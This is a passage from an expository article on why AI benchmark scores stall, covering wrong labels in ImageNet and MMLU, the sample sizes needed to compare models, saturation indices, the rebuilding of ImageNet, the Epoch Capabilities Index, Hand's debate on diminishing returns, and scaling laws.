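That figure is too low, because workers saw only the flagged items. When experts checked a sample of the others, spending 67 seconds on each photograph compared with the workers' five, they found problems with 16 percent of the labels. Northcutt and colleagues therefore put the total for ImageNet closer to 20 percent. That total includes photographs that are labeled correctly but also show a second category. Without those, the experts' results imply that about 9 percent of the labels are wrong.

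Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole test from scratch. Seven annotators trained by the team worked through groups of related categories with suggestions from image-recognition programs. At first they tried to label every visible object, but the results depended on how hard each person looked, so they labelled only objects that stand out at first sight. They judged about 12 percent of the original labels to be wrong, including those on the 3.8 percent of photographs that show nothing from the 1,000 categories. A third of the photographs show more than one category.

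Some corrections required research, such as tracing a picture of a "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah to establish that it was really a sidewinder. The new labels surely contain mistakes too, because none of the team's seven members was an expert in such species. On a set of difficult photographs where GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, disagreed with the annotators, they accepted its answer or added it to theirs about half the time.

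### Scoring above the ceiling

If 12 percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier would score about 88 percent on the full test. The best classifiers reached that score around the beginning of 2020 and then passed it. To score higher than 88 percent, they must have given some of the same wrong answers as the labellers.

This is possible because the training labels came from the same process as the test labels. Suppose 70 percent of all sidewinder photographs are labeled "horned viper". A program that learns to answer "horned viper" for these photographs will match 70 percent of their labels, while one that correctly answers "sidewinder" will match at most 30 percent.

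Beyer and colleagues found the same effect in photographs with several objects. A picture labelled "desktop computer" usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A classifier that identified every object in the picture and picked one at random would match the label 29.9 percent of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71.1 percent of the time, so it had learned something about which object the label tends to name. Gains on the original labels also went with smaller gains on the new ones among the stronger classifiers. An extra point on the original labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the classifiers, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

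Volkov and colleagues left out the photographs that show none of the categories, which leaves 48,114, of which 4,150 have a wrong original label. A perfect classifier could therefore match at most 91.4 percent of the original labels. EVA-02, the best classifier they tested, nearly reached that limit with 91.3 percent, even though it matched only 91.4 percent of the new labels. To get its score on the original labels, it must have reproduced at least 1,370 of the wrong ones, about a third.

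This also gives a reason to distrust one very high result. *StableTTA* (2026) reports scores of about 96 percent for several networks with a technique that adjusts a classifier's answers during the test without further training. The same technique raises AlexNet from 56.5 to 89.3 percent. If Volkov and colleagues are right about the labels, a classifier that scores 96 percent on all 50,000 photographs must reproduce about two thirds of the wrong labels, which is hard to explain by better recognition of what is in the pictures.

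### When correct labels change the ranking

A classifier that reproduces labelling mistakes may lose its lead when the labels are corrected. Northcutt and colleagues examined 1,428 ImageNet photographs for which most of the workers checking the labels had agreed on a different one. Among 34 models scored on these photographs, the large network NASNet ranked first with the original labels and the small ResNet-18 ranked last. With the corrected labels, ResNet-18 ranked first and NASNet 29th. The rankings on the whole test didn't change, because such photographs make up only 2.9 percent of it. The researchers calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if that share rose to about 9 percent, as it might in a company's less carefully labelled data.

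The selection of photographs may have exaggerated this reversal. A ResNet-50 flagged the photographs, and the corrected labels were its alternative answers, which workers then confirmed. Networks that resemble ResNet-50 therefore probably had an advantage on this subset.

The newer audit covered nearly the full test and found that the new labels changed the results. On the original labels, DINOv3 led SigLIP, a network that learned from captioned images, by 1.6 points. On the new labels it trailed by 0.2, so the two are about level. GPT-5.4, a later general-purpose model, gained 5.1 points from the correction, whereas EVA-02 gained 0.05. Networks trained on ImageNet's labels had learned its labeling patterns, while the general-purpose models had been losing points for correct answers. Even after the correction, GPT-5.4 reached only 77.6 percent, so wrong labels accounted for a small part of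 its gap to the top.

### The mistakes that remain

Vasudevan and colleagues tested whether label errors explain the whole plateau by examining every apparent mistake that one strong classifier made on a subset of about 20,000 test photographs. An earlier team had recorded several acceptable labels for these photographs. The classifier had a top-1 accuracy of 89.5 percent on the full test and made 676 apparent mistakes on the subset.

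Five of the researchers reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes and discussed the ones they disagreed about. In one case the classifier had answered "taxi" for an ordinary-looking yellow car. The reviewers recognised a bridge in the background, looked up what taxis in that city look like, and concluded that the classifier was right. They dismissed 298 of the mistakes because the answer was correct or unclear, or the label was faulty. The other 378 were real, and about 40 percent of those were "major", meaning that a person who understood the categories would find them obviously wrong. For example, the classifier had mistaken some dough for a jigsaw puzzle.

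| What counts as an error | Errors per 1,000 photographs |
|---|---|
| Any answer except the single original label | 105 |
| Any answer outside the list of acceptable labels | 37 |
| Any answer that the reviewers also judged wrong | 21 |
| An obviously wrong answer | 9 |

(The first row covers the full test, and the other rows only the subset.)

By this count, four fifths of the apparent errors disappear. Another classifier, with a top-1 accuracy of 90.9 percent, reached 98.6 percent after the same kind of review. In an earlier experiment, the best human scored 97.4 percent on 1,000 of the photographs.

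Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed only the answers that the test had counted as wrong, so their corrections were almost certain to raise the score. If the classifier repeated a wrong label, the test counted the answer as correct and they did not review it. Volkov and colleagues did check such cases and found an error rate of 8.6 percent for their best classifier, about six times the 1.4 percent that Vasudevan and colleagues found for theirs.

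Much of that gap depends on which labels are correct. About two thirds of EVA-02's errors in the newer audit are on photographs where the annotators overruled the original label, and they may sometimes have been wrong to do so. The other third, about 1,390 errors, are harder to dispute because the old and new labels agree. They amount to 3.2 percent of the 43,964 photographs with matching labels. EVA-02 therefore still makes real errors, but far fewer than its headline score suggests.

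Some of the real errors have also been disappearing. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong classifiers had made an obvious mistake. Most older networks got 10 to 25 of them right. The version of CoCa that scored 91.0 percent on the full test got 42 right. The classifier the researchers had started with got none right, by construction, although its top-1 score was only 1.5 points lower. The researchers hadn't used the 91.0 percent version to choose the photographs, but another version of CoCa was among the four classifiers.

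### Harder tests with worse labels

When scores on a test stall, building a harder test from the items that classifiers get wrong can greatly increase the share of wrong labels. In the earlier example, a classifier that scored 90 percent had 100 apparent errors, 60 of which were due to wrong labels. A new test built from those 100 items would have wrong labels on 60 percent of them, compared with 6 percent in the original.

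*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports this problem in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that classifiers find difficult. An estimated 36 percent of its labels are wrong, give or take about four points, so a perfect classifier would score only about 64 percent. The estimate relies partly on an AI judge, but for 5,464 of the images the audit used new annotations by Volkov and colleagues, and 32 percent of those images had no correct label. A score in the sixties could therefore come from an excellent classifier or from a mediocre one that tends to make the same mistakes as the labellers.

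### Language and speech

Tests for programs that process text also contain wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues found that at least 2.9 percent of the labels were wrong in a set of film reviews marked as positive or negative, and estimated that 3.9 percent were wrong in a set of Amazon product reviews.

The best-known case is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers use to compare language models. For MMLU-Redux (2024), Gema and colleagues checked thousands of MMLU questions by hand and estimated that about 6.5 percent contain errors, such as a wrong answer key or an unclear question. In the virology section, more than half of the questions they checked were faulty. A model that answered every sound question correctly but was marked wrong on every faulty one would score about 93.5 percent.

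Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up questions from fifteen existing tests to make what they call "platinum" benchmarks. Even with the bad questions removed, the leading models of the time still got some primary-school arithmetic problems wrong. Such errors had been easy to dismiss as noise when the tests contained many mistakes.

Checking by hand is slow, so some researchers use models to find the errors. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) describes a procedure for MMLU that collects the questions two models both got wrong, has a GPT model answer them, and compares its answers with the official ones. This takes little human effort, but if the GPT model contradicts the answer key, either could be wrong. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes.

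Santhoshkumar (2026) built *TamilEOT*, a set of 18,485 clips from telephone conversations in Tamil. The task is to decide, from up to eight seconds of audio, whether a speaker has finished or only paused, so that an automated phone agent can reply at the right time. The first labels came from a simple rule that treated any pause inside a segment of the transcript as unfinished speech. A listener who heard a sample of those clips without seeing the labels agreed with only 44.4 percent of the labels. Santhoshkumar then had a commercial AI model that can process audio relabel the original clips, for $5.69. Its answers matched the listener's on 97.5 percent of the sample.

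Santhoshkumar estimated the label ceiling by dividing the test clips into two groups. Two independent sources agreed on the label for 62.3 percent of the clips, and about 99.3 percent of those labels were correct. The other 37.7 percent were disputed, and about 93.5 percent of their labels were correct. The weighted average gives an estimated ceiling of 97.1 percent, 11 points above the best classifier's score of 86.1 percent.

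The estimate is rough because it rests on 197 clips and one listener, but it would have to be badly wrong to close a gap of that size. Missing information is also an unlikely explanation, because the labelling model and the listener had only the clips and still agreed nearly every time. Of the six changes to training that Santhoshkumar tried, only a larger network clearly improved the score.

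## Tests that can no longer separate the best systems

A test with perfect labels can still fail to show which of two good systems is better, because its items are only a sample of those it could have included. A different sample would have given each system a slightly different score.

### How many items a comparison needs

Suppose a classifier is right on 90 percent of all the images it could ever meet, and a test draws 1,000 of them at random. The score will land near 90 percent but rarely exactly on it. The usual measure of how far it strays is the standard error,

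√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is the true accuracy and *n* the number of items. Here it comes to 0.95 percentage points. About 95 percent of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, so this classifier will usually score between 88.1 and 91.9 percent. With 10,000 items the range shrinks to between 89.4 and 90.6.

Comparing two systems takes more items, because both scores stray. If each system gets its own sample of *n* items, the standard error of the difference is

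√((*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂)) / *n*).

Researchers usually treat a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A gap between 90 and 91 percent accuracy meets this threshold when each system has answered about 6,600 items. Even then, researchers would detect a true one-point gap only about half the time, because the measured gap is smaller than the true gap as often as it is larger. Detecting it four times in five takes about 13,500 items per system.

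Developers usually test both systems on the same items, and far fewer items are then needed to tell them apart. An unusually hard batch lowers both scores, and only the items that exactly one system gets right affect the gap. If the better system alone is right on 3 percent of the items and the weaker one alone on 2 percent, the gap is still one point, but about 1,900 items are enough to establish it. This reduction comes entirely from shared mistakes. If the two systems' errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 17 percent of the items, and establishing the gap would take the full 6,600.

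ImageNet tests classifiers on 50,000 photographs, so a difference of about 0.35 points between two classifiers near 91 percent is reliable, even if we ignore that both were tested on the same photographs. A shortage of photographs therefore can't explain why the top scores have barely moved. Many tests of language models, however, have only a few hundred or a few thousand questions, which is too few to reliably separate systems with such similar scores.

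### Saturation, stagnation and the count of 29

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text-based benchmarks for language models, mostly taken from developers' own reports. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the test seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated. The cause might be a noisy test or a weakness that all current systems share, and a new kind of system could spread the scores out again.

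To put a number on the bunching, they take the five best scores on each benchmark and calculate

index = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of that difference.

The index is 1 if all five systems tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues label values of at least 0.7 "high" and values of at least 0.9 "very high".

They calculate the standard error in an unusual way, replacing the number of items with its square root, so a test with 10,000 items counts as if it had 100. The benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. Without the adjustment, the largest would have such small standard errors that they would nearly always look unsaturated.

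The adjustment can reverse the result. Suppose the best system scores 92 percent on a test of 10,000 items and the fifth-best scores 90. If the test is counted as 100 items, the standard error is 4.0 points, so *R* is 0.49 and the index is 0.78, or "high". If all 10,000 items are counted, the standard error is 0.40 points, so *R* is 4.9 and the index is practically zero. An ordinary significance test would support the second result, since a gap of nearly five standard errors is very unlikely to be luck.

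Akhtar and colleagues give details for five benchmarks. The last column below shows their calculation redone with every item counted. A value above 1.96 means that the first and fifth systems differ reliably.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Published index | Gap in standard errors, every item counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly renewed questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
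| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 |

LiveBench and MATH-500 can't separate their leaders, but LiveCodeBench can, despite its "high" index. With the reduced sample, even the 11.4-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam would fall short of 1.96 standard errors, which can't be right for a test of 2,500 questions. Some extra allowance for error is reasonable because public leaderboards often mix results from different set-ups, which the sampling formula ignores. But the square-root reduction is a crude substitute for measuring how much those set-ups matter.

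Nearly half of the benchmarks (29 of 60) have an index of at least 0.7, including 14 at 0.9 or more. Akhtar and colleagues' own sensitivity check shows how much this result depends on the adjustment. When every item is counted, the benchmarks keep nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of them, or 18 percent, stay in the same one of the five bins from "very low" to "very high". Counting more items can only lower the index, so the other 49 must have moved down. At least four of the 15 benchmarks in the "high" bin therefore dropped out of it, and the total of 29 would fall to 25 at most. It would probably fall much further, because some of the 11 were presumably already in the bottom bin and could not move lower.

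Not all 29 are saturated in the strict sense, either. The index takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so it doesn't distinguish a test that has been solved from one on which every system is stuck. The leaders on LiveBench are bunched at about 79 percent, which Akhtar and colleagues regard as a sign of stagnation. As evidence about a plateau, that is very different from the 98 to 99 percent on MATH-500, where there is little room left to improve.

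Since the order of the benchmarks survives the change of method, comparisons between kinds of benchmark are on firmer ground than the count. They are still fairly weak:

- Older benchmarks are somewhat more bunched. The share with an index of at least 0.7 is 42.9 percent for those up to two years old and 54.5 percent for those over five, but the trend is not statistically significant. In a model that combined all the factors, age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors. The effect of size is partly built in, because the number of items is part of the index.
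- Benchmarks curated by experts are less bunched than others of similar age, and some, such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, still separate the leaders after years of use. The crowdsourced ones are older on average, though, which makes the two effects difficult to disentangle.
- Secrecy made no visible difference. Many researchers expect public questions to wear out sooner, because they can end up in the text that models learn from. But only four of the 60 benchmarks keep their questions private, so the comparison could have missed anything short of a huge effect.

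The best systems' scores are no closer together on multiple-choice benchmarks than on those that require a written answer. Benchmarks in several languages seem to separate these systems better than English-only ones, but they are also 16 months newer on average.

### Building ImageNet a second time

If researchers keep whatever scores best on the same test photographs year after year, they may end up with classifiers that suit those photographs but are no better than earlier ones on any others. Scores would then have kept rising after progress had stopped.

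Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same large collection its creators had used, matched the mix of keywords within each category, and had two team members act as the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period. At least ten online workers, given instructions close to the original ones, marked whether each photograph showed the category. The team then chose 10,000 photographs that the workers had accepted about as often as the original ImageNet images, and removed wrong labels by hand.

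Every classifier did worse on the new images:

| Test | Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The best one tested | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | An older method without deep learning | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | The best one tested | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Sampling error on the new test sets is only about one percentage point either way, so chance can't explain drops this large. But the classifiers' ranking hardly changed. The leader on CIFAR-10 stayed first. On ImageNet, the leader fell to third, the fourth-placed classifier moved up to first, and AlexNet stayed 64th.

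The classifiers developed since AlexNet extended their lead over earlier ones when tested on new photographs that nobody had tuned to. Each point gained on the original test went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. If the gains since AlexNet had come from tuning to the old photographs, they would have disappeared on the new ones.

Those extra points are less impressive than they look, because fewer points are available near 100 percent. The best CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 percent, while the older method's less than doubled. The ranking is better evidence because it is the same whether one compares correct answers, errors or ratios.

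Recht and colleagues couldn't exclude a milder kind of overfitting that affects all classifiers about equally. Their result is also limited to image classifiers up to 2019, which learned from a fixed training set. A language model trained on much of the internet may have had the test questions in its training data, and rebuilding ImageNet can't show how much that inflates its scores.

The choice of photographs probably lowered the scores. The team assembled two more ImageNet sets from the same pool, using stricter selection. All three sets had correct labels.

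| How the team chose the photographs | Average share of workers who accepted each one | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance matched to the original test | 73% | −11.8 |
| At least 70 percent acceptance | 85% | −3.2 |
| The most widely accepted in each category | 93% | +2.1 |

The 14-point gap between the first and last rows is about as large as the spread in accuracy among nearly all the neural networks after AlexNet. The same classifier might score 76 percent on one of these sets and 90 percent on another, even if every label is correct. The people who assemble a test can move its scores that far by being stricter about which pictures to include, which casts doubt on the idea of a barrier at 90 percent.

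Recht and colleagues sketched a simple model to show how rankings can stay the same despite such a shift. Each classifier has a skill level, each image has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty. Harder images then lower every score without changing the order. They offered the model as an illustration, not an established explanation.

### Joining many tests on one scale

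Much the same idea makes it possible to follow progress after individual tests wear out. The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and its method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each AI model. As Epoch AI sets it out, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

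1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × (*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *a* is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent.

A statistical procedure estimates these numbers by finding the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores together. This is possible because many models have been tested on several of the benchmarks. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder. A chain of these overlaps connects easy tests from years ago to hard ones that no early model was tested on. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing budgets, so a rising trend isn't built in. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130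 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

The formula also shows why a single test seems to stall. ARC-AGI and WeirdML (a set of machine-learning tasks) have the same estimated difficulty, about 145, but ARC-AGI's slope is much steeper (0.21, against 0.08).

| Model's index | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 23% | 4% |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
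| 170 | 88% | 99% |

Going from 140 to 150 adds 47 points on ARC-AGI, but going from 160 to 170 adds only about four. The gains shrink near 100 percent, as they did in the earlier example of steadily halving errors.

On the index, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a test as steep as ARC-AGI goes from about 5 percent to 95 percent in two years. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, wrote in October that the upward trend "continues unabated". The following month, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Whatever has happened to individual tests, the index shows no plateau. (It can also reveal changes of pace, which matter for the question of whether language models stalled.)

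The individual scores are less reliable than the trend. Lee reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but by November the score was 169. Epoch AI refits the scale as new results arrive, and in 2026 it adopted a new statistical model to get better-justified margins of error (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). A lead of two or three points may therefore not last.

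A single overall score also doesn't show which tasks a model is good at. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trailed by 164 to 167 on software benchmarks alone. The one-dimensional formula has to treat such differences as noise. It also doesn't allow for a label ceiling below 100 percent, so a test with many wrong answers in its key could make the best models look weaker than they are.

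The index also needs a steady supply of harder tests, because Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent. If every benchmark were saturated, no new model would qualify. The scores also don't all come from the same set-up, and Epoch AI called the original work "just an early attempt" that still needed a way to make them fully comparable.

Even a reliable index would measure performance on benchmarks, which may not carry over to a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

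## Why each further gain costs more

Scores can also improve more slowly when the test is sound and the ceiling is still far away, because each gain takes more effort than the last. That effort can go into cleverer methods, or into more data and computing for existing ones. Statisticians were arguing about how much cleverer methods helped well before the deep-learning boom.

### What a simple method already achieves

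In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), the statistician David Hand argued that newer classifiers had brought much less practical progress than their inventors reported. He argued that a simple method captures most of the possible improvement on a typical problem, and that the rest is so small that ordinary uncertainty about the problem can outweigh it.

Hand's simple method was linear discriminant analysis, which dates from 1936. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. Hand picked ten data sets at random and searched the literature for the lowest error rate that anyone had reached on each. The starting point was a trivial rule that always gives the most common category:

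share of possible gain = (trivial error − linear error) / (trivial error − best error).

| Data set | Trivial rule's error | Linear method's error | Best method's error | Share of possible gain | Linear errors per error of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (parts of outdoor images) | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% | 5.9 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% | 1.1 |
| House votes (American politicians' parties) | 38.6% | 4.6% | 2.7% | 95% | 1.7 |
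| Vehicle (silhouettes) | 75.0% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 88% | 1.5 |
| Satimage (land seen by satellite) | 75.8% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 89% | 1.9 |
| Heart Cleveland (heart disease) | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Splice (DNA sequences) | 47.5% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 95% | 1.7 |
| Waveform21 (simulated waves) | 66.7% | 0.4% | 0.35% | 99.9% | 1.1 |
| Led7 (simulated digit display) | 90.0% | 26.5% | 26.5% | 100% | 1.0 |
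| Breast Wisconsin (tumours) | 34.5% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 96% | 1.5 |

The linear method achieves at least about 85 percent of the possible gain on every data set. Hand suspected that the best published results were close to the irreducible error, and the Led7 results fit that suspicion. The Led7 data come from a simulated display with faulty segments, so the irreducible error can be calculated. It is about 26 percent, which left neither method anything to gain. The Waveform21 row must contain a mistake, because it lists an error below 1 percent for simulated data with an irreducible error of about 14 percent. Leaving the row out doesn't change the pattern.

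Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If the first method cuts the error rate from 50 to 15 percent, all later methods together can remove at most 15 points. Useful measurements also overlap. Hand worked through an example in which every measurement has the same correlation τ with the quantity to be predicted and the same correlation ρ with every other measurement. The share of the variation that *d* measurements explain simplifies to

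*d* × τ² / (1 + (*d* − 1) × ρ).

If τ and ρ are both 0.5, one measurement explains 25 percent of the variation, two explain 33 percent, three explain 37.5 percent and four explain 40 percent. Even an unlimited number would explain only 50 percent. Each new measurement is as informative on its own as the first, but most of its information is already in the earlier ones. If the measurements were uncorrelated (ρ = 0), four would explain all of the variation.

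Robert Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, supported Hand with results on decision trees, which classify an input through a series of questions about it. In 1993 Holte had found that a tree using a single feature was usually only about three percentage points less accurate than the much larger trees built by C4.5, a leading program of the time. In the newer results, which cover 15 data sets, one level of questions raised accuracy by an average of 16.6 points over the trivial rule, and a second level added 5.4.

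Some data sets depart sharply from these averages. On four of them, the second level of questions raised accuracy more than the first. On one of these, accuracy went from 52.2 percent with no questions to 66.1 percent with one level and 86.9 percent with two. On four others, the second level made the tree worse. Diminishing returns are therefore only a tendency, and a team that stops after one disappointing step may miss a bigger gain from the next.

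### Gains smaller than the uncertainty

A test score predicts future performance only if future inputs resemble the test data. Hand had records of 92,258 customers who took out two-year loans from a major British bank between 1993 and 1997. He trained a linear classifier and a decision tree on 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers to predict who would repay, then tracked how both performed on later customers. The tree performed better at first, but its lead faded at around the 40,000th customer.

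The bank must wait two years to find out which loans went bad. By the time it could train a classifier on those early customers, it would be considering roughly its 40,000th applicant. The tree would have lost its advantage just as the bank began using it. According to Hand, this happens because broad patterns in customers' behaviour outlast the fine details that give a complex method its extra accuracy.

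The correct labels can also change. Banks often count a customer as having defaulted after three months of missed payments, and if a bank switched to four, some of its labels would change. Approving a bad loan and refusing a good one also have different costs, which the bank may not know in advance. Any of these uncertainties could be larger than the gain from a new method that lowers the error rate by half a percentage point.

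Holte agreed in general but said that one of these problems has a solution. He and a colleague had developed "cost curves", which plot a classifier's expected cost for every combination of error costs and class frequencies. Comparing two classifiers' curves shows where each has the lower expected cost, so a small difference can be meaningful even when nobody knows the true costs. Holte conceded that there was no such remedy for shifts within a class, such as borrowers who start to behave differently.

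Jerome Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, accepted nearly all of Hand's premises but rejected his conclusion. He argued that later gains can be important even if early ones are easier. He focused on the table's last column. On six of the ten data sets, the linear method made at least 45 percent more errors than the best one, and on Segmentation it made nearly six times as many. If a program that reads postcodes makes twice as many mistakes, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail. Friedman had never seen a problem in which costs followed Hand's "share of possible gain".

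Friedman also doubted that old methods cope better with change. Most modern methods have a setting that controls how closely they fit the training data, and a user who expects change can choose a looser fit. When there are many more measurements than examples, as in genetics, the old linear method fails completely.

In *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand conceded that the ratio of error rates might be the sensible measure for postcodes, where the inputs hardly change. For other problems, he would put little trust even in a tenfold improvement, from one error in 1,000 to one in 10,000, because a slight shift in the inputs could erase it. He added that new kinds of measurement usually help more than new classifiers. Friedman thought that good training data usually mattered more than the choice of classifier.

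Much of this dispute is about whether to measure gains in accuracy points or by the share of errors removed. But whether complex methods keep their lead when inputs change is a factual question, and the answer depends on the task. The lead faded in Hand's loan data, but the best deep network's accuracy lead over an older method grew on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt CIFAR-10 test. Hand's argument applies much better to tables of customer data, where someone has already chosen the informative columns, than to raw images, where the classifier has to find the informative features.

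### Gains that vanished in fair comparisons

Hand and Friedman agreed that published comparisons favour new methods. Inventors know how to get the best out of their own method and have less reason to tune competing methods. Friedman routinely ignored the apparent winner of a study and looked at how the other methods ranked.

Two studies from 2020 show how much difference this can make in deep learning. One is the comparison of a decade's pruning techniques that *Science* reported on in May 2020. Pruning removes connections from a neural network to make it smaller and faster with little loss of accuracy. For *What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Davis Blalock and colleagues at MIT collected the results of 81 papers and found that they could not rank the methods. The papers used 49 data sets and 132 network designs, in combinations that rarely matched. About a quarter of the papers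 compared their method with no earlier pruning method, and another quarter with only one. A decade of reported gains had left no reliable record of how much pruning had improved, though this doesn't prove that it had stopped improving.

Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim ran the comparison themselves in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a search can find them. Researchers had reported large gains over methods from 2006. Musgrave and colleagues gave about a dozen methods the same network, the same data and the same amount of tuning, and most of the gains disappeared. Some of the original papers had given the new method a stronger network than the old one, and some had tuned their settings on the test set.

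Duncan McElfresh and colleagues also studied the kind of data that Hand used, tables with a row for each case and a column for each measurement. For their 2023 paper *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, they compared 19 methods on 176 such data sets. The main comparison was between neural networks and boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. On a surprisingly large number of data sets, the difference between the two was negligible or mattered less than lightly tuning the trees.

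Newer methods have since become more competitive. *TabArena*, a benchmark that Nick Erickson and colleagues launched in 2025, uses 51 data sets selected by hand from more than a thousand. Boosted trees were still strong, but neural networks had caught up when given enough computing time and combined with one another. On small data sets, the best results came from networks pretrained on a huge number of other tables, many of them artificial. However, TabArena ranks methods by how often they beat others, which reveals little about the size of their advantage, so a method that was a tenth of a point better on every data set would come first by a wide margin.

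Those pretrained networks roughly fit the guess at the end of Hand's 2006 article that the next big advance would come from more powerful data storage and processing.

### How error falls with more data

A scaling law describes what more data or computing can be expected to buy. Its usual form for data is

E(n) = E∞ + a × n^(−b),

where *n* is the number of training examples, E(n) is the error rate after training on them, and E∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The constant *a* sets the size of the reducible part, and the exponent *b* determines how fast it shrinks. To halve the reducible part, a developer has to multiply the data by 2^(1/b).

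| Exponent *b* | Data needed to halve the reducible error | Data needed to remove nine tenths of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 2,150 times |
| 0.1 | 1,000 times | 10 billion times |

Suppose that E∞ is 5 percent, *b* is 0.3, and a classifier trained on a million examples has an error rate of 15 percent, or an accuracy of 85 percent. Accuracy rises to 90 percent with ten million examples, 92.5 percent with 100 million and 93.75 percent with a billion. Each percentage point takes an average of 1.8 million additional examples in the first step, 36 million in the second and 720 million in the third. Anyone watching that classifier would say that 90 percent was easy and anything higher was very hard, although the method keeps improving according to the same formula.

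The early evidence that real systems follow such curves came from *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, a 2017 paper by Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu. They trained networks on larger and larger portions of a data set, looked for the best network size for each portion, and plotted the error that remained on new data. The error followed a power law in image classification, speech recognition, translation and text prediction. The exponent was about 0.3 for images and speech, but only about 0.07 for next-word prediction, where they measured the average loss instead of an error rate. At 0.07, halving the reducible loss takes roughly 20,000 times the data.

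The Baidu team also found that better network designs lowered *a* in the formula but left *b* unchanged, so the curve moved down without getting steeper. Such improvements are more valuable where adding data reduces error slowly. Halving *a* reduces error as much as using ten times the data when *b* is 0.3, and as much as using a thousand times the data when *b* is 0.1. But each design improvement lowers the error only once, and halving it again with data alone requires the same multiple of data as before.

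Under a law of this kind, returns diminish from the first example, so *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* reserves the phrase for results worse than the known power laws predict. This distinction helps test for a plateau. A developer who halves the reducible error by using ten times the resources may be on the expected curve, but if the same increase brings no improvement, either the error has reached E∞ or the law no longer holds. The formula is not guaranteed to hold outside the range of the data it was fitted to.

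### The $100 billion forecast

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* and a 2021 follow-up article, Neil Thompson and colleagues used such a curve to estimate how much computing further gains require. Statistical theory suggests that improving performance by a factor of *k* takes at least *k*² times as much data. If the network has to grow along with the data, the computing grows by a factor of at least *k*⁴, because a larger network has to process more examples. Halving the error rate would then take at least 16 times as much computing.

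The computing used by published systems had grown much faster than this minimum. On ImageNet, it had grown with roughly the ninth power of the improvement, so halving the error rate took about 500 times as much computing. Extending the trend, Thompson and colleagues calculated that the best ImageNet error rate would fall to 5 percent by 2025, but that training the system would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. They were warning that the trend could not continue without a change in methods.

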